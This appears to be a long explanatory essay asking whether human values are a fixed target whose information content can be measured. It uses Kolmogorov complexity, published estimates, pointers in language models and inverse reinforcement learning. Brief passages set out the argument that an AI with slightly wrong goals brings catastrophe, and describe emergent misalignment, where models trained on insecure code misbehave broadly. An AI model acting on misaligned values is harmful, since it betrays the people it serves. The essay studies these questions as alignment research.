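# Do human values form a fixed target whose information content can be counted?

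## What it means to count the bits in human values

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short set of rules captures everything people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it in essays from 2007 onwards, and many arguments that such AI is dangerous have since used it as a premise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Yudkowsky among others for the view that values are complex, ambiguous and dependent on context, and adds that most values are implicit, meaning that people act on them without noticing.

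The thesis takes its measure of complexity from computer science, where an object is complex if every computer program that produces it is long. Program length is measured in bits, so the thesis is a claim about a quantity, and it makes sense only if there is a definite object to measure. That object, called the target here, is the particular set of values that an AI is supposed to end up with.

### Yudkowsky's three claims

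The fullest statement of the thesis is *Complexity of value*, which Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. It starts from an AI that can't observe people or get their advice once its programmers finish it. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI's preferences must contain a large amount of data for it to do the right things. The argument combines three claims: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

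Intrinsic complexity means that the target consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI offers a universe full of tiny learning algorithms, all receiving high rewards. After some correction it offers a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction a human being in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that people want their relationships to be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. Each answer adds information that the earlier answers did not imply, so specifying the target takes more bits.

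Yudkowsky also appeals to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good name. These values are hard to reduce to one another. A weak optimizer of happiness might promote freedom, because a little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a powerful one would find a more effective means, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the list as one of the most comprehensive and says that almost any philosopher who has considered what is intrinsically valuable will find an answer represented in it. It also notes that the list omits wild places and animal species, which some people now value for their own sake. The list is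 good evidence that people value more than one thing, but weaker evidence of how many things they value.

Incompressibility is the further claim that no clever principle reduces all these facts to a few lines. Yudkowsky supports it with a counting argument about strings of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings and fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹ (about 6 × 10²³) has a program that short. Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is correct but much weaker than it could be. The argument covers strings picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values and may have left a great deal of pattern in them. Yudkowsky concedes that no single proof rules out every proposed simplification, but still treats the counting argument as the main reason to expect, in advance, that all of them will fail. Yudkowsky cites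 past attempts, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of all human value to better compression of sensory information, only as a further warning.

Fragility is the claim that a small error in specifying human values can destroy most of the value. *Value is Fragile*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks a dislike of repetition.

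All three rest on a contrast with factual reasoning. Good reasoning about facts seems to have a small core, which is to prefer simpler hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. A system that learns from varied factual problems can pick up that core and then solve new ones. This is how brains that evolved to find fruit trees later arrived at general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on moral problems A, B and C may still go wrong on D.

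### Description length

To make "a large amount of data" exact, fix a universal programming language U, meaning one in which a programmer can write any program at all. LISP and Java both qualify. The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, so its description length is tiny. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about 10,000 bits, because even the shortest program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record.

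Often the reader of a description already knows something useful. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the conditional description length of x given some auxiliary information y as

K(x | y) = min { length(p) : U(p, y) = x }

The program can use y, and the length of y is not counted. K(x | y) is never much larger than K(x), since a program can ignore y, but it can be enormously smaller. Frankena's list has about 600 characters in English, or some 4,900 bits in the ordinary eight-bit code. But those bits pick out friendship and justice only for a reader who already knows what the words mean, and a program that started from nothing would have to include all that knowledge. For Yudkowsky's AI, which gets no further look at humans, the relevant length is something like the unconditional one, K(target). For an AI that has read a library of human text, it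 is K(target | library), and a pointer might be enough, meaning a short instruction that picks out the target from information the AI already holds. Yudkowsky calls such indirect routes "meta" solutions and denies only that there is a simple direct solution.

Description length ignores running time, and Yudkowsky himself raises a case where this matters. Suppose a machine with perhaps 100 internal states could re-run whole evolutionary histories, discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and stop at one that resembles humanity closely enough to pick out what humans value. A short program would then specify the target, and the plain statement that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity would be false. Yudkowsky reasonably sets the machine aside because it needs an unrealistic amount of computing and would do terrible things along the way, and the article's formal truth condition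 covers only "viable and acceptable" methods of building AI. The careful version of the thesis therefore concerns a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also limits running time and moral harm, for which Yudkowsky gives no formula.

There is also no general way to calculate K. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x), as does a file compressor, but no algorithm can compute in every case how far the true value lies below that bound. The thesis requires a lower bound ("at least this many bits"), which is harder to prove. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a sound system of axioms can prove near-incompressibility for only finitely many strings, so claims of this kind tend to be conjectures. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports the conjecture that a formal specification of many tasks would take more than a million lines of code, and it lists email drafting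 and translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify.

### The constant in the invariance theorem

K depends on the choice of language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we take the shortest Java program that prints x and put a translator, a LISP program that runs Java code, in front of it. The combination is a LISP program that prints x, so the shortest LISP program for x is longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works with the languages swapped, and neither translator depends on x.

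For long sequences of data, this makes the choice of language unimportant. If c is 1,000 bits and the data have a description length of a billion bits, the choice shifts the count by at most one part in a million, and by less as the data grow. But a fixed target does not grow, and the theorem does not limit the size of c. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and remark that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) ran into this problem in *LT^2C^2* with short binary sequences that people had made up while trying to be random. They write that the choice of machine is a fundamental problem at that length.

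*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language that works exactly like an ordinary one, except that one very short program prints a string of the designer's choice. The language is still universal, and the theorem still holds. If the designer chooses a complete specification of human values as the string, the description length of those values drops to a few bits.

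Most people will call that cheating, since the designer has moved the bits into the definition of the language. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, took this view in 1965. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes him as supposing that "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes a definite number. This is a good reply if the target takes millions of bits, because a choice between LISP and Java then hardly matters, but if the target takes 500, that choice could account for most of the answer.

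What counts as reasonable has become less clear since 1965. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a version of K in which a large language model replaces the universal machine. A program is then a string of bits that fixes the random draws by which the model chooses its words, so a text to which the model assigns probability P takes roughly log₂(1/P) bits. An account of human values in fluent English would have a short program. But a translator from this language into LISP may have to include the model itself, and a model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. Although nobody rigged the model to favour one string, it contains a great deal that people have written. Using the model as the language leaves that material out of the count, so the result is a conditional description length. A count of bits means little until its author has stated both the language and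 the information left uncounted.

### What the bits describe

Description length is defined for strings, so counting the bits in human values requires writing those values down as a string. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers two standard forms for this. One is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and the other is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that also reflects strength of preference.

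The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff fit these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. In general, if u fits, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Utilities that differ only in scale and zero point express the same values, so a fair count includes no bits for choosing between them.

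Suppose someone ranks ten outcomes, labelled A to J, with no ties, where each outcome is a different way the next century might go. Ten outcomes could come first, nine could come second, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. If we list the rankings in alphabetical order and number them, each number identifies one ranking, and specifying it takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits (22 in whole binary digits). Choosing the top outcome accounts for 3.3 of these bits, the second for 3.2, the ninth for exactly 1, and the last for none, because only one outcome remains.

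The 21.8-bit figure is conditional because it assumes a reader who already has the descriptions of A to J and the numbered list. Given those, the figure is exact and does not depend on the programming language. The bare description length of the same ranking would be almost useless, because Kolmogorov put the disagreement between languages at hundreds of bits, many times more than the quantity being measured.

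Recording strength of preference takes more bits. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 removes the free choice of scale and zero point. There are 90 ways to choose the worst and best of the ten outcomes, so specifying them takes 6.5 bits. Each of the other eight utilities takes about 10 bits to specify to three decimal places. The total is about 86 bits, and it rises with every further decimal place.

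The count also rises with the number of outcomes. Ranking 20 outcomes takes 61 bits, and ranking 100 takes 525. An AI acting in the world would meet more outcomes than anyone can list. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, describes someone who tries to wish for their mother's rescue from a burning building, has to exclude one terrible way of granting the wish after another, and ends up with a giant lookup table of verdicts. A rule can replace the table and keep the count from growing. "Prefer the outcome with more happiness" is as short for a billion outcomes as for ten, provided that the happiness of each outcome is already known. In these terms, the thesis is that the shortest rule that reproduces the target's verdicts across all the outcomes that matter is still long. Yudkowsky notes that the rule cannot be infinitely long, because a finite brain produces the verdicts.

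### From bits to danger

*Complexity of value*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, links complexity to danger by arguing that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximize human values because they have high Kolmogorov complexity. For the ten outcomes, a random guess at the ranking has one chance in 3,628,800 of being correct, or about 2 to the power −21.8.

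The same holds for programs. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. The probability of getting a particular program p is 2 to the power −length(p), and the probability of getting the output x is the sum of these probabilities over every program that prints x. Bédard credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, and it works provided each program marks its own end. Up to a constant factor, the sum equals 2 to the power −K(x). For a target of 8,000 bits, that is about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸.

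Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A highly capable AI can have almost any goal; intelligence alone does not lead it to good ones. (Yudkowsky calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
2. The target has a large description length.
3. The ordinary way of building an AI does not put those bits into its goals.
4. So an AI will, by default, end up with values other than the target.
5. Values that miss the target, even narrowly, lead to outcomes that people would find close to worthless.
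6. A powerful enough AI gets the outcomes it aims for, and so the default result is a catastrophe.

The coin tosses belong to step 3. Nobody builds an AI that way, and without some claim about how AI systems acquire their goals, step 2 gives no probability. Step 3 is also about an AI's goals, not its knowledge. In a May 2024 note at the start of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky insists that the bits measure what people must get a superintelligence to want, and that he never suggested in the essay that it would be unable to understand human values. Not everyone thinks this distinction saves the original argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* holds that people at MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier than they once thought, because language models understand human values so well.

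### What a count has to fix

Step 2 speaks of the target as if there were only one. Training practice often makes the same assumption: *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that current methods for tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static. Before anyone can count, at least four things need an answer:

- Whose values? One person's, a nation's, or those of everyone alive; and if there are many people, what procedure combines them?
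- At what time? Today's values differ from those of 1800, and probably from those of 2200.
- After what reflection? The target might be what people want now, or what they would want if they knew more and thought longer.
- Within what tolerance? How far may an AI's values depart from the target and still be acceptable?

Each reasonable set of answers gives one admissible reading of "human values", and each reading has its own description length. *Position Paper* (2025) concludes from the variety of cultures and ideologies that nobody can rigorously define a unique set of values for an AI to align with. That may well be right, but it does not refute step 2, because every admissible reading might take millions of bits to describe. The choice of reading would then hardly matter to the argument.

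Yudkowsky's article leaves these questions open. Its claim depends on whether a simple specification could achieve "enough of the possible value, for reasonable definitions of value", and someone still has to decide what "enough" and "reasonable" mean. Yudkowsky is explicit about the question of reflection. He concedes that nobody can establish for certain that Frankena's list won't fit into a short program until somebody settles on a sufficiently definite metaethics, that is, an account of what makes a value judgement correct. His example is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree.

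## Existing estimates and the different things they measure

Estimates of the information content of human values range from under 2,000 bits to 8 trillion bits. They differ mainly because they describe different objects, leave different information out of the count, and allow different amounts of computing. Very little of the gap comes from disagreement about what people are like.

### A library for a cautious AI

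The LessWrong post *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the most explicit estimate, 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes (800 million to 8 trillion bits). It is a Fermi estimate, a chain of rough guesses meant to get close to the right power of ten.

The post begins with an upper bound. The human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming society, the table by which cells translate genes into proteins, and some facts about the Earth's climate and chemistry come to something like 10 gigabytes. Given unlimited computing power, a researcher could use this data to simulate human beings atom by atom, then whole societies, and study the simulated people to learn their values to any precision. So with unlimited computing power, specifying the part of human values that doesn't depend on history or social context can't take much more information than the genome contains. The bound may be ten or a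 hundred times too high, because much of our DNA probably does little.

The amount of information needed to specify a genome depends on what the recipient already has. *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) starts from the 6.06 billion letters in a woman's two sets of chromosomes, which take up 12.1 billion bits at two bits a letter. Compression reduces this to about 4.6 billion, largely because the two sets are nearly identical. A recipient who already has a reference human genome needs only the differences, which fit into less than 120 million bits. Dynomight also guesses that someone could shorten the DNA to between 2 and 25 per cent of the original and still get the same person. That would be 30 to 375 megabytes. (The article gives twice as much because it takes a total already in bits and multiplies it by two bits per letter again.) All these figures cover the whole body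 as well as values.

An AI only slightly more capable than people could not run the simulation, so the post estimates how much such an AI would have to read instead. The high estimate is 100 volumes of 1,000 pages on each of 100 subjects, including medicine, ergonomics, sociology, ecology and anything else that helps an AI avoid killing, injuring or silencing people. The post puts these ten million pages at 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte (10¹² bytes) with plenty of illustrations. The 100-gigabyte figure is generous, since plain text at 3,000 characters a page would fill only 30 gigabytes.

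The low end of the range, about 10⁸ bytes, comes from comparisons with zookeeping and parenting. Zookeepers keep most species alive, and breed most of them, without analysing their genomes. The post estimates that ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, about 100 megabytes, would let a competent AI do the same for one species. A handful of good parenting books, perhaps 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how people raise their children, and the post's guess is that everything parents learn about the job comes to ten times that. The post acknowledges that zoo animals don't live especially well, but humans, unlike animals, can explain what is wrong.

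Parents also have an instinct for how other people will react, which an AI would lack. The post therefore gives the AI a future language model and counts only the prompts, not the model's size, on the grounds that companies will build such a model whether or not anybody works on alignment. The result is a conditional description length for a starting point rather than for the target itself. The starting point is enough information to give an AI a reasonable chance of reaching the target, if it keeps learning what people want and acts cautiously meanwhile. The post adds that a finished model of human values in a usable format might be "truly vast".

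Even as an estimate of the starter kit, the high end is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. An AI with a language model and a copy of the internet already has most of those textbooks. A commenter on the post notes that values are much less complex relative to a snapshot of the internet, and that this relative complexity is more relevant. The post itself states a preference for supplying a bibliography. If the AI has a numbered catalogue of 100 million books, picking out 10,000 of them takes about 15 bits a book, or 147,000 bits in all, compared with up to 8 trillion bits for the books themselves.

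### How computing time changes the count

The post's ceiling, 10 gigabytes, is lower than the top of its practical range, a terabyte. This looks like a mistake but isn't one. Description length with a limit of t steps on running time is

Kᵗ(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x within t steps }

Raising the time limit t never lengthens the shortest description, because every program that finished under the old limit still finishes under the new one. With enough time, a computer can simulate people growing from a genome and work out what a textbook on them would contain, so the textbook is needed only when there is too little time to do this.

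Arbital's extreme case is the machine of roughly 100 states that re-runs evolution until it gets a species like ours. Yudkowsky doesn't convert the machine into bits. Suppose it is a Turing machine, a device that moves along a tape of 0s and 1s and follows a fixed table of instructions. Each of the 100 states needs one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, so the table has 200 entries. An instruction writes one of two symbols, moves one of two ways, and goes to one of 101 states (the hundred, plus a halt). Each entry therefore has 2 × 2 × 101 = 404 possibilities, or 8.66 bits, and the whole table takes about 1,730 bits. If the machine couldn't recognise humanity and a programmer had to tell it which of a hundred billion species to keep, the species' number would add another 37 bits.

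In Yudkowsky's own illustration, a full definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, so the evolution machine is less than a quarter as long. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists, but it is plausible because the known laws of physics are short and human beings are among the things they produce. The machine can also be shorter because it only has to produce a species relatively similar to humanity. Reproducing our exact history could take many more bits.

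The careful version of the thesis excludes the evolution machine because no one will ever run it. But the time limit that excludes it makes the count depend on how much computing power the AI's builders have, and the count may fall when they get more. That dependence is ordinary for a measure of how difficult an engineering project is, but strange for a measure of the size of human values.

### Values and their generator

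The genome ceiling depends on simulating people as they grow up, because genes encode the generator of an adult's values rather than the values themselves. This generator is the inborn system of learning and reward that turns experience into likes, loyalties and principles. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew this distinction when a reader asked whether the genome's small size contradicts the complexity of value. Wentworth agrees that human values are not algorithmically simple. But he argues that because the genome is limited in size, whatever people can't learn from their surroundings should amount to at most tens or hundreds of components, each about as complicated as a fuzzy face detector.

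Call the generator G and a person's experience E. The person's values are what G produces from E, and two bounds follow:

K(values | E) ≤ K(G) + c

K(values) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c

Here c is the small number of bits needed for an instruction to run G on E. A small generator makes the first bound small but hardly affects the second, because experience contains so much information. If a child hears 15,000 words a day for 18 years, that is about 100 million words, or a billion bits from speech alone at ten bits a word. Only a little of this information may end up in the child's values, but we can't work out how much from the genome.

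A rough figure for G itself can be based on a remark by the researcher Steven Byrnes. According to a footnote in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the same question, he speaks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the brain's "steering system", which handles innate drives. Three thousand lines of 40 characters would make roughly a million bits. Pseudocode omits details that its reader can fill in, so the real program would be longer.

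Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a genome can specify. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They can expect it to learn the concept of a tree, but they can't write code that finds and rewards that concept, because they don't know before training which circuits will hold it. The same limit applies to genes. The cortex, where people probably store most of what they learn about the world, seems to start out more or less random, so genes can't specify in advance where a concept such as death will be stored. Genes can connect a crude detector of cute faces to the nerves coming from the eye, which are always in the same place, but they can't easily connect anything to the thought of betraying a partner or helping a friend.

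Turner's best evidence concerns people blind from birth. Their brains use the cortex differently, so a genetic circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes directly access several such concepts at 3 per cent. He raised it to 30 per cent in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that confines chosen learning to a chosen region of an artificial network. If engineers can reserve a location for a concept before the network learns it, evolution may have done something similar.

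If Turner is right, the genome holds no compact list of what people value, and an AI would have to go through something like a human upbringing to get from the generator to the values. Wentworth thinks an AI given the kind of data people grow up with should reconstruct their values to within the ordinary variation between people in similar surroundings.

Stone Age people had much the same genes as we do but apparently different values, so the genome can't serve as a measure of the target. The differences between our values and a forager's come from experience, and somebody has to choose which experience the AI gets. A commenter on the *Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* post makes the parallel point that an AI trained with a very simple reward can still learn complicated values from complicated data. A critic of Wentworth's distinction concludes from the Stone Age example that the generator is too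 narrow to matter much for alignment. That goes too far, since a generator given a forager's experience ought to produce different results from one given the internet.

### Dimensions and description length

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution forced human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that people's values are learnable only because of this. It measures the size of those values by dimension, the number of independent quantities that a person's choices depend on.

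The post uses a result by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from demonstrations. An AI watches an expert act and assumes that the expert is maximizing a weighted sum of k features of the situation. The AI knows the features but not the weights. To perform nearly as well as the expert, it is enough for the AI to see m demonstrations, where

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

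The accuracy parameter ε is 0.1 in the post's calculation, and δ, the permitted chance of failure, is 0.05. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert plans: about 10 steps for 0.9 and about 100 for 0.99. The formula then gives:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Planning about 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million demonstrations | 212 million |
| Planning about 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

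Going from 1,000 features to 10 cuts the requirement by a factor of 177, which the post rounds to 200. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values really takes at least 20 billion samples.

The formula doesn't support that. It gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but a cleverer or luckier learner might need far fewer. It also assumes that the AI already has the features. Given the features, the values take few bits to specify. At ten bits per weight, ten features take 100 bits and a thousand take 10,000. But if one of the features is "a good human relationship", this count leaves out most of the difficulty Yudkowsky described, which lies in defining that feature.

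The post also quotes a study of language models in which four components of a model's internal activity, covering about 15 per cent of the variation, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training on human preferences. A commenter cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in many unrelated ways. Often one or a few directions inside the model control the change. A direction is a pattern across the numbers that make up the model's internal state, and researchers can shift that state along it. The small number of directions suggests that models represent good and bad along a few simple axes.

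Another commenter replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number means something only to a system that already has a concept of elephants, and the same is true of a number for goodness.

This seems right, and the sizes support it. In a model whose internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, a direction takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits a number. The knowledge that makes the direction mean "good" is in the model's weights. The commenter who raised emergent misalignment accepts this and offers an upper bound. Some models with a decent approximation of goodness have only 8 billion weights, so at one byte each, the approximation fits into 8 gigabytes along with everything else the model knows. That is 64 billion bits, about a million times as many as the direction takes.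 The share that concerns goodness is unknown, and the commenter would like someone to measure it.

It is still worth knowing how many dimensions values have. The post predicts that if there are around ten, then after a person has answered about 150 questions asking them to choose between two options, further questions should add little predictive power. If an experiment confirmed this, an AI that already shares our concepts could learn one person's priorities quickly. The result would not reduce our uncertainty about the size of the concepts.

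### Whether a pointer saves any bits

A direction inside a trained model is one kind of pointer. Much of the hope that alignment will be easier than Yudkowsky expected depends on pointers in general. On this view, human values might be large, complicated and fragile, and still follow almost entirely from the text a model reads in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict words. Developers would then have to supply only the pointer to those values.

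The main objection to pointers came up in a discussion of the computer scientist Aran Nayebi's lower bound on the resources alignment requires, which rises with the number of values. The objector argued that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities, so someone still has to supply the information that narrows that space down, in pretraining if not later. The defender of pointers replied that this was obvious, but that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. A pretraining text of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) holds roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and developers collect it anyway.

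Both of them can be right, because they are adding up different columns. For any model M,

K(target) ≤ K(M) + K(target | M) + c

Pretraining moves information about people into M, which can greatly shrink the last conditional term without changing the total. The total is the right measure of how complicated human values are, but a developer who already has M needs to supply only the information in the conditional term. That term is usually the relevant one for the danger argument, since developers pretrain their models on human text anyway.

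A short pointer works only if the model already contains something close to the target. If the model holds a million candidate value systems and one of them is close enough, 20 bits will select it. If none is, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. The developers also have to find the right 20 bits. A model contains separate concepts of what is good, what people call good, and what gets high marks from a tired human rater, and these agree most of the time in training. Phrases such as "what people would want after reflection" are also pointers, and whoever follows them still has to work out what that reflection would conclude.

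### Instructions for a model that can read

AI companies now write down the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic intends for its model Claude and is about 190,000 characters long. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) gives its length as 84 pages, and *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives it as over 35,000 tokens. At eight bits per character, the document takes about 1.5 million bits. A language model that could encode it at, say, three bits per token would need only about 105,000 bits.

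Neither figure is the size of a good set of values. Askell and colleagues write that they expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because it learned from human text. They generally prefer judgement to rules, and they use "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, without listing everything that care involves. As with Frankena's list, the count leaves out the knowledge needed to understand the words. It is K(document | a model that reads English), and it omits the model and all the other training that shapes Claude's behaviour. The document also describes a character for an AI, including a priority on not undermining human oversight that no account of human values would contain in that form.

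The conditional length is shorter still for a model that has already learned the text. Willison reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its instructions, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training. A model can recite values without having them, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

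OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version organizes its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, avoidance of harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz's wording of these values in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) takes up about 110 characters, or 880 bits. The rest of the Spec explains how to apply them and what to do when they conflict.

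Faithfulness to human intent requires a model to go beyond what it has read and look to a living person, who supplies much of the content only while the model is working. Under the Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer, but should not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has made. Arbital's thesis concerns an AI that gets no further look at people, so it does not cover a model that can ask. The length of such a model's written instructions is a poor guide to how much it will eventually need to find out.

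### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Object measured | Information assumed free | Computing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,730 bits, from the 100-state machine in Arbital | A procedure that finds the values of some species like humanity | None | Enough to re-run evolution many times |
| About 10 gigabytes, the ceiling in *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* | Human nature, apart from history and social context | The laws of physics and a simulator | Enough to simulate societies atom by atom |
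| 4.6 billion bits, from Dynomight | One person's DNA | None beyond the decompression program | An ordinary computer |
| Under 120 million bits, from Dynomight | The same DNA | A reference human genome | An ordinary computer |
| Thousands of lines of pseudocode, Byrnes's figure | The innate "steering system", a part of the generator of values | A reader who can fill in the details | A lifetime of learning, to get from there to values |
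| 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, from *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* | A starter kit for an AI that keeps learning what people want | A language model and a copy of the internet | A mildly superhuman AI |
| 10 dimensions rather than 1,000, from *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* | The weights a person gives to known features | The features | No stated limit |
| At most 8 gigabytes, from a comment on the same post | One model's approximation of goodness, with all its other knowledge | The software that runs the model | An ordinary AI server |
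| About 1.5 million bits, the text by Askell and colleagues | The character Anthropic wants Claude to have | A model that already understands English and people | Training and running a current model |

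## Whether one person at one moment has definite values

"Human values" should be easiest to define exactly when it means what one person values today, without reflection or consulting anyone else. If some of what this person values is indefinite, any count that starts from individuals will also be partly indefinite.

### Preferences, rules and criteria

A ranking of outcomes or a utility function records a person's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that most of the 94 alignment papers it examined never define values and use preferences as a stand-in for them.

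Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, distinguish values from preferences and rules. They imagine a Christian girl who asks a chatbot what to do about a possible abortion. One person judging the chatbot's reply might prefer left-wing abortion policies, and another might follow a rule, such as obeying a religious leader. Neither counts as a value under their definition, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". One such criterion is whether the reply helps the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. Similarly, someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cherishes about the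 friendship.

The information to be counted is different for each of these. A full order of preference over the ten outcomes A to J takes 21.8 bits. A rule that sorts the same outcomes into permitted and forbidden takes at most 10 bits, one per outcome. If a person applies three criteria in strict order of priority, and the reader already knows how every outcome scores on each, specifying that order takes only 2.6 bits, because there are six possible orders. Most of the information is then in the meaning of the criteria, as it was with Frankena's list.

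Klingefjord and colleagues note that choice theorists have shown how to calculate preferences from underlying criteria. Preferences alone don't determine the criteria, though, because many sets of criteria produce the same ranking of ten outcomes but place an eleventh differently. An AI could therefore have the ranking exactly right and still lack the values behind it.

### Behaviour, rewards and planners

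Nobody can observe criteria or utilities directly, so the usual plan is to infer them from what people do. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a reward function that scores each action in each situation. Abbeel and Ng's learning from demonstrations is one form of it. This inference requires some assumption about how people act on what they want, and people make systematic mistakes in doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, behaviour puts no limit on what the person wants.

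They give the AI every advantage. It already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so more watching would teach it nothing. It has to split the policy into two parts. One is the reward function R, with scores between −1 and 1. The other is the planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's good sense, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if

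p(R) = π

Take a woman who sets her alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. The sensible explanation is that she wants to get up early and has little willpower at six o'clock. At least three other pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

- **A perfect maximizer.** The reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always picks the highest score. She wants to set the alarm, and she also wants to switch it off.
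- **A perfect minimizer of the negated reward.** The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always picks the lowest score. At every moment she does what she least wants to do.
- **An empty reward.** The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner outputs her policy whatever reward function it receives. She wants nothing.

The planner that ignores its input would produce the same behavior with any other reward function, so what she does is compatible with every possible set of wants. This is a serious problem for an AI that acts on a guess about what she wants. The AI's regret is the gap between the best score it could have achieved and the score it gets. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

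More data helps when the AI already knows the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes work on such cases, some of which narrows down the reward by combining information from several environments. It contrasts this work with Armstrong and Mindermann's case, where the AI must learn the reward and planner together. Known biases can even be useful. In a simulation from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker always goes round a hole towards the larger of two rewards, which reveals nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted walker heads for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything, but an observer can infer that it has value only if they know the walker is short-sighted.

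### Why the shortest explanation need not be the sensible one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence, and description length gives a precise way to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory doesn't help here.

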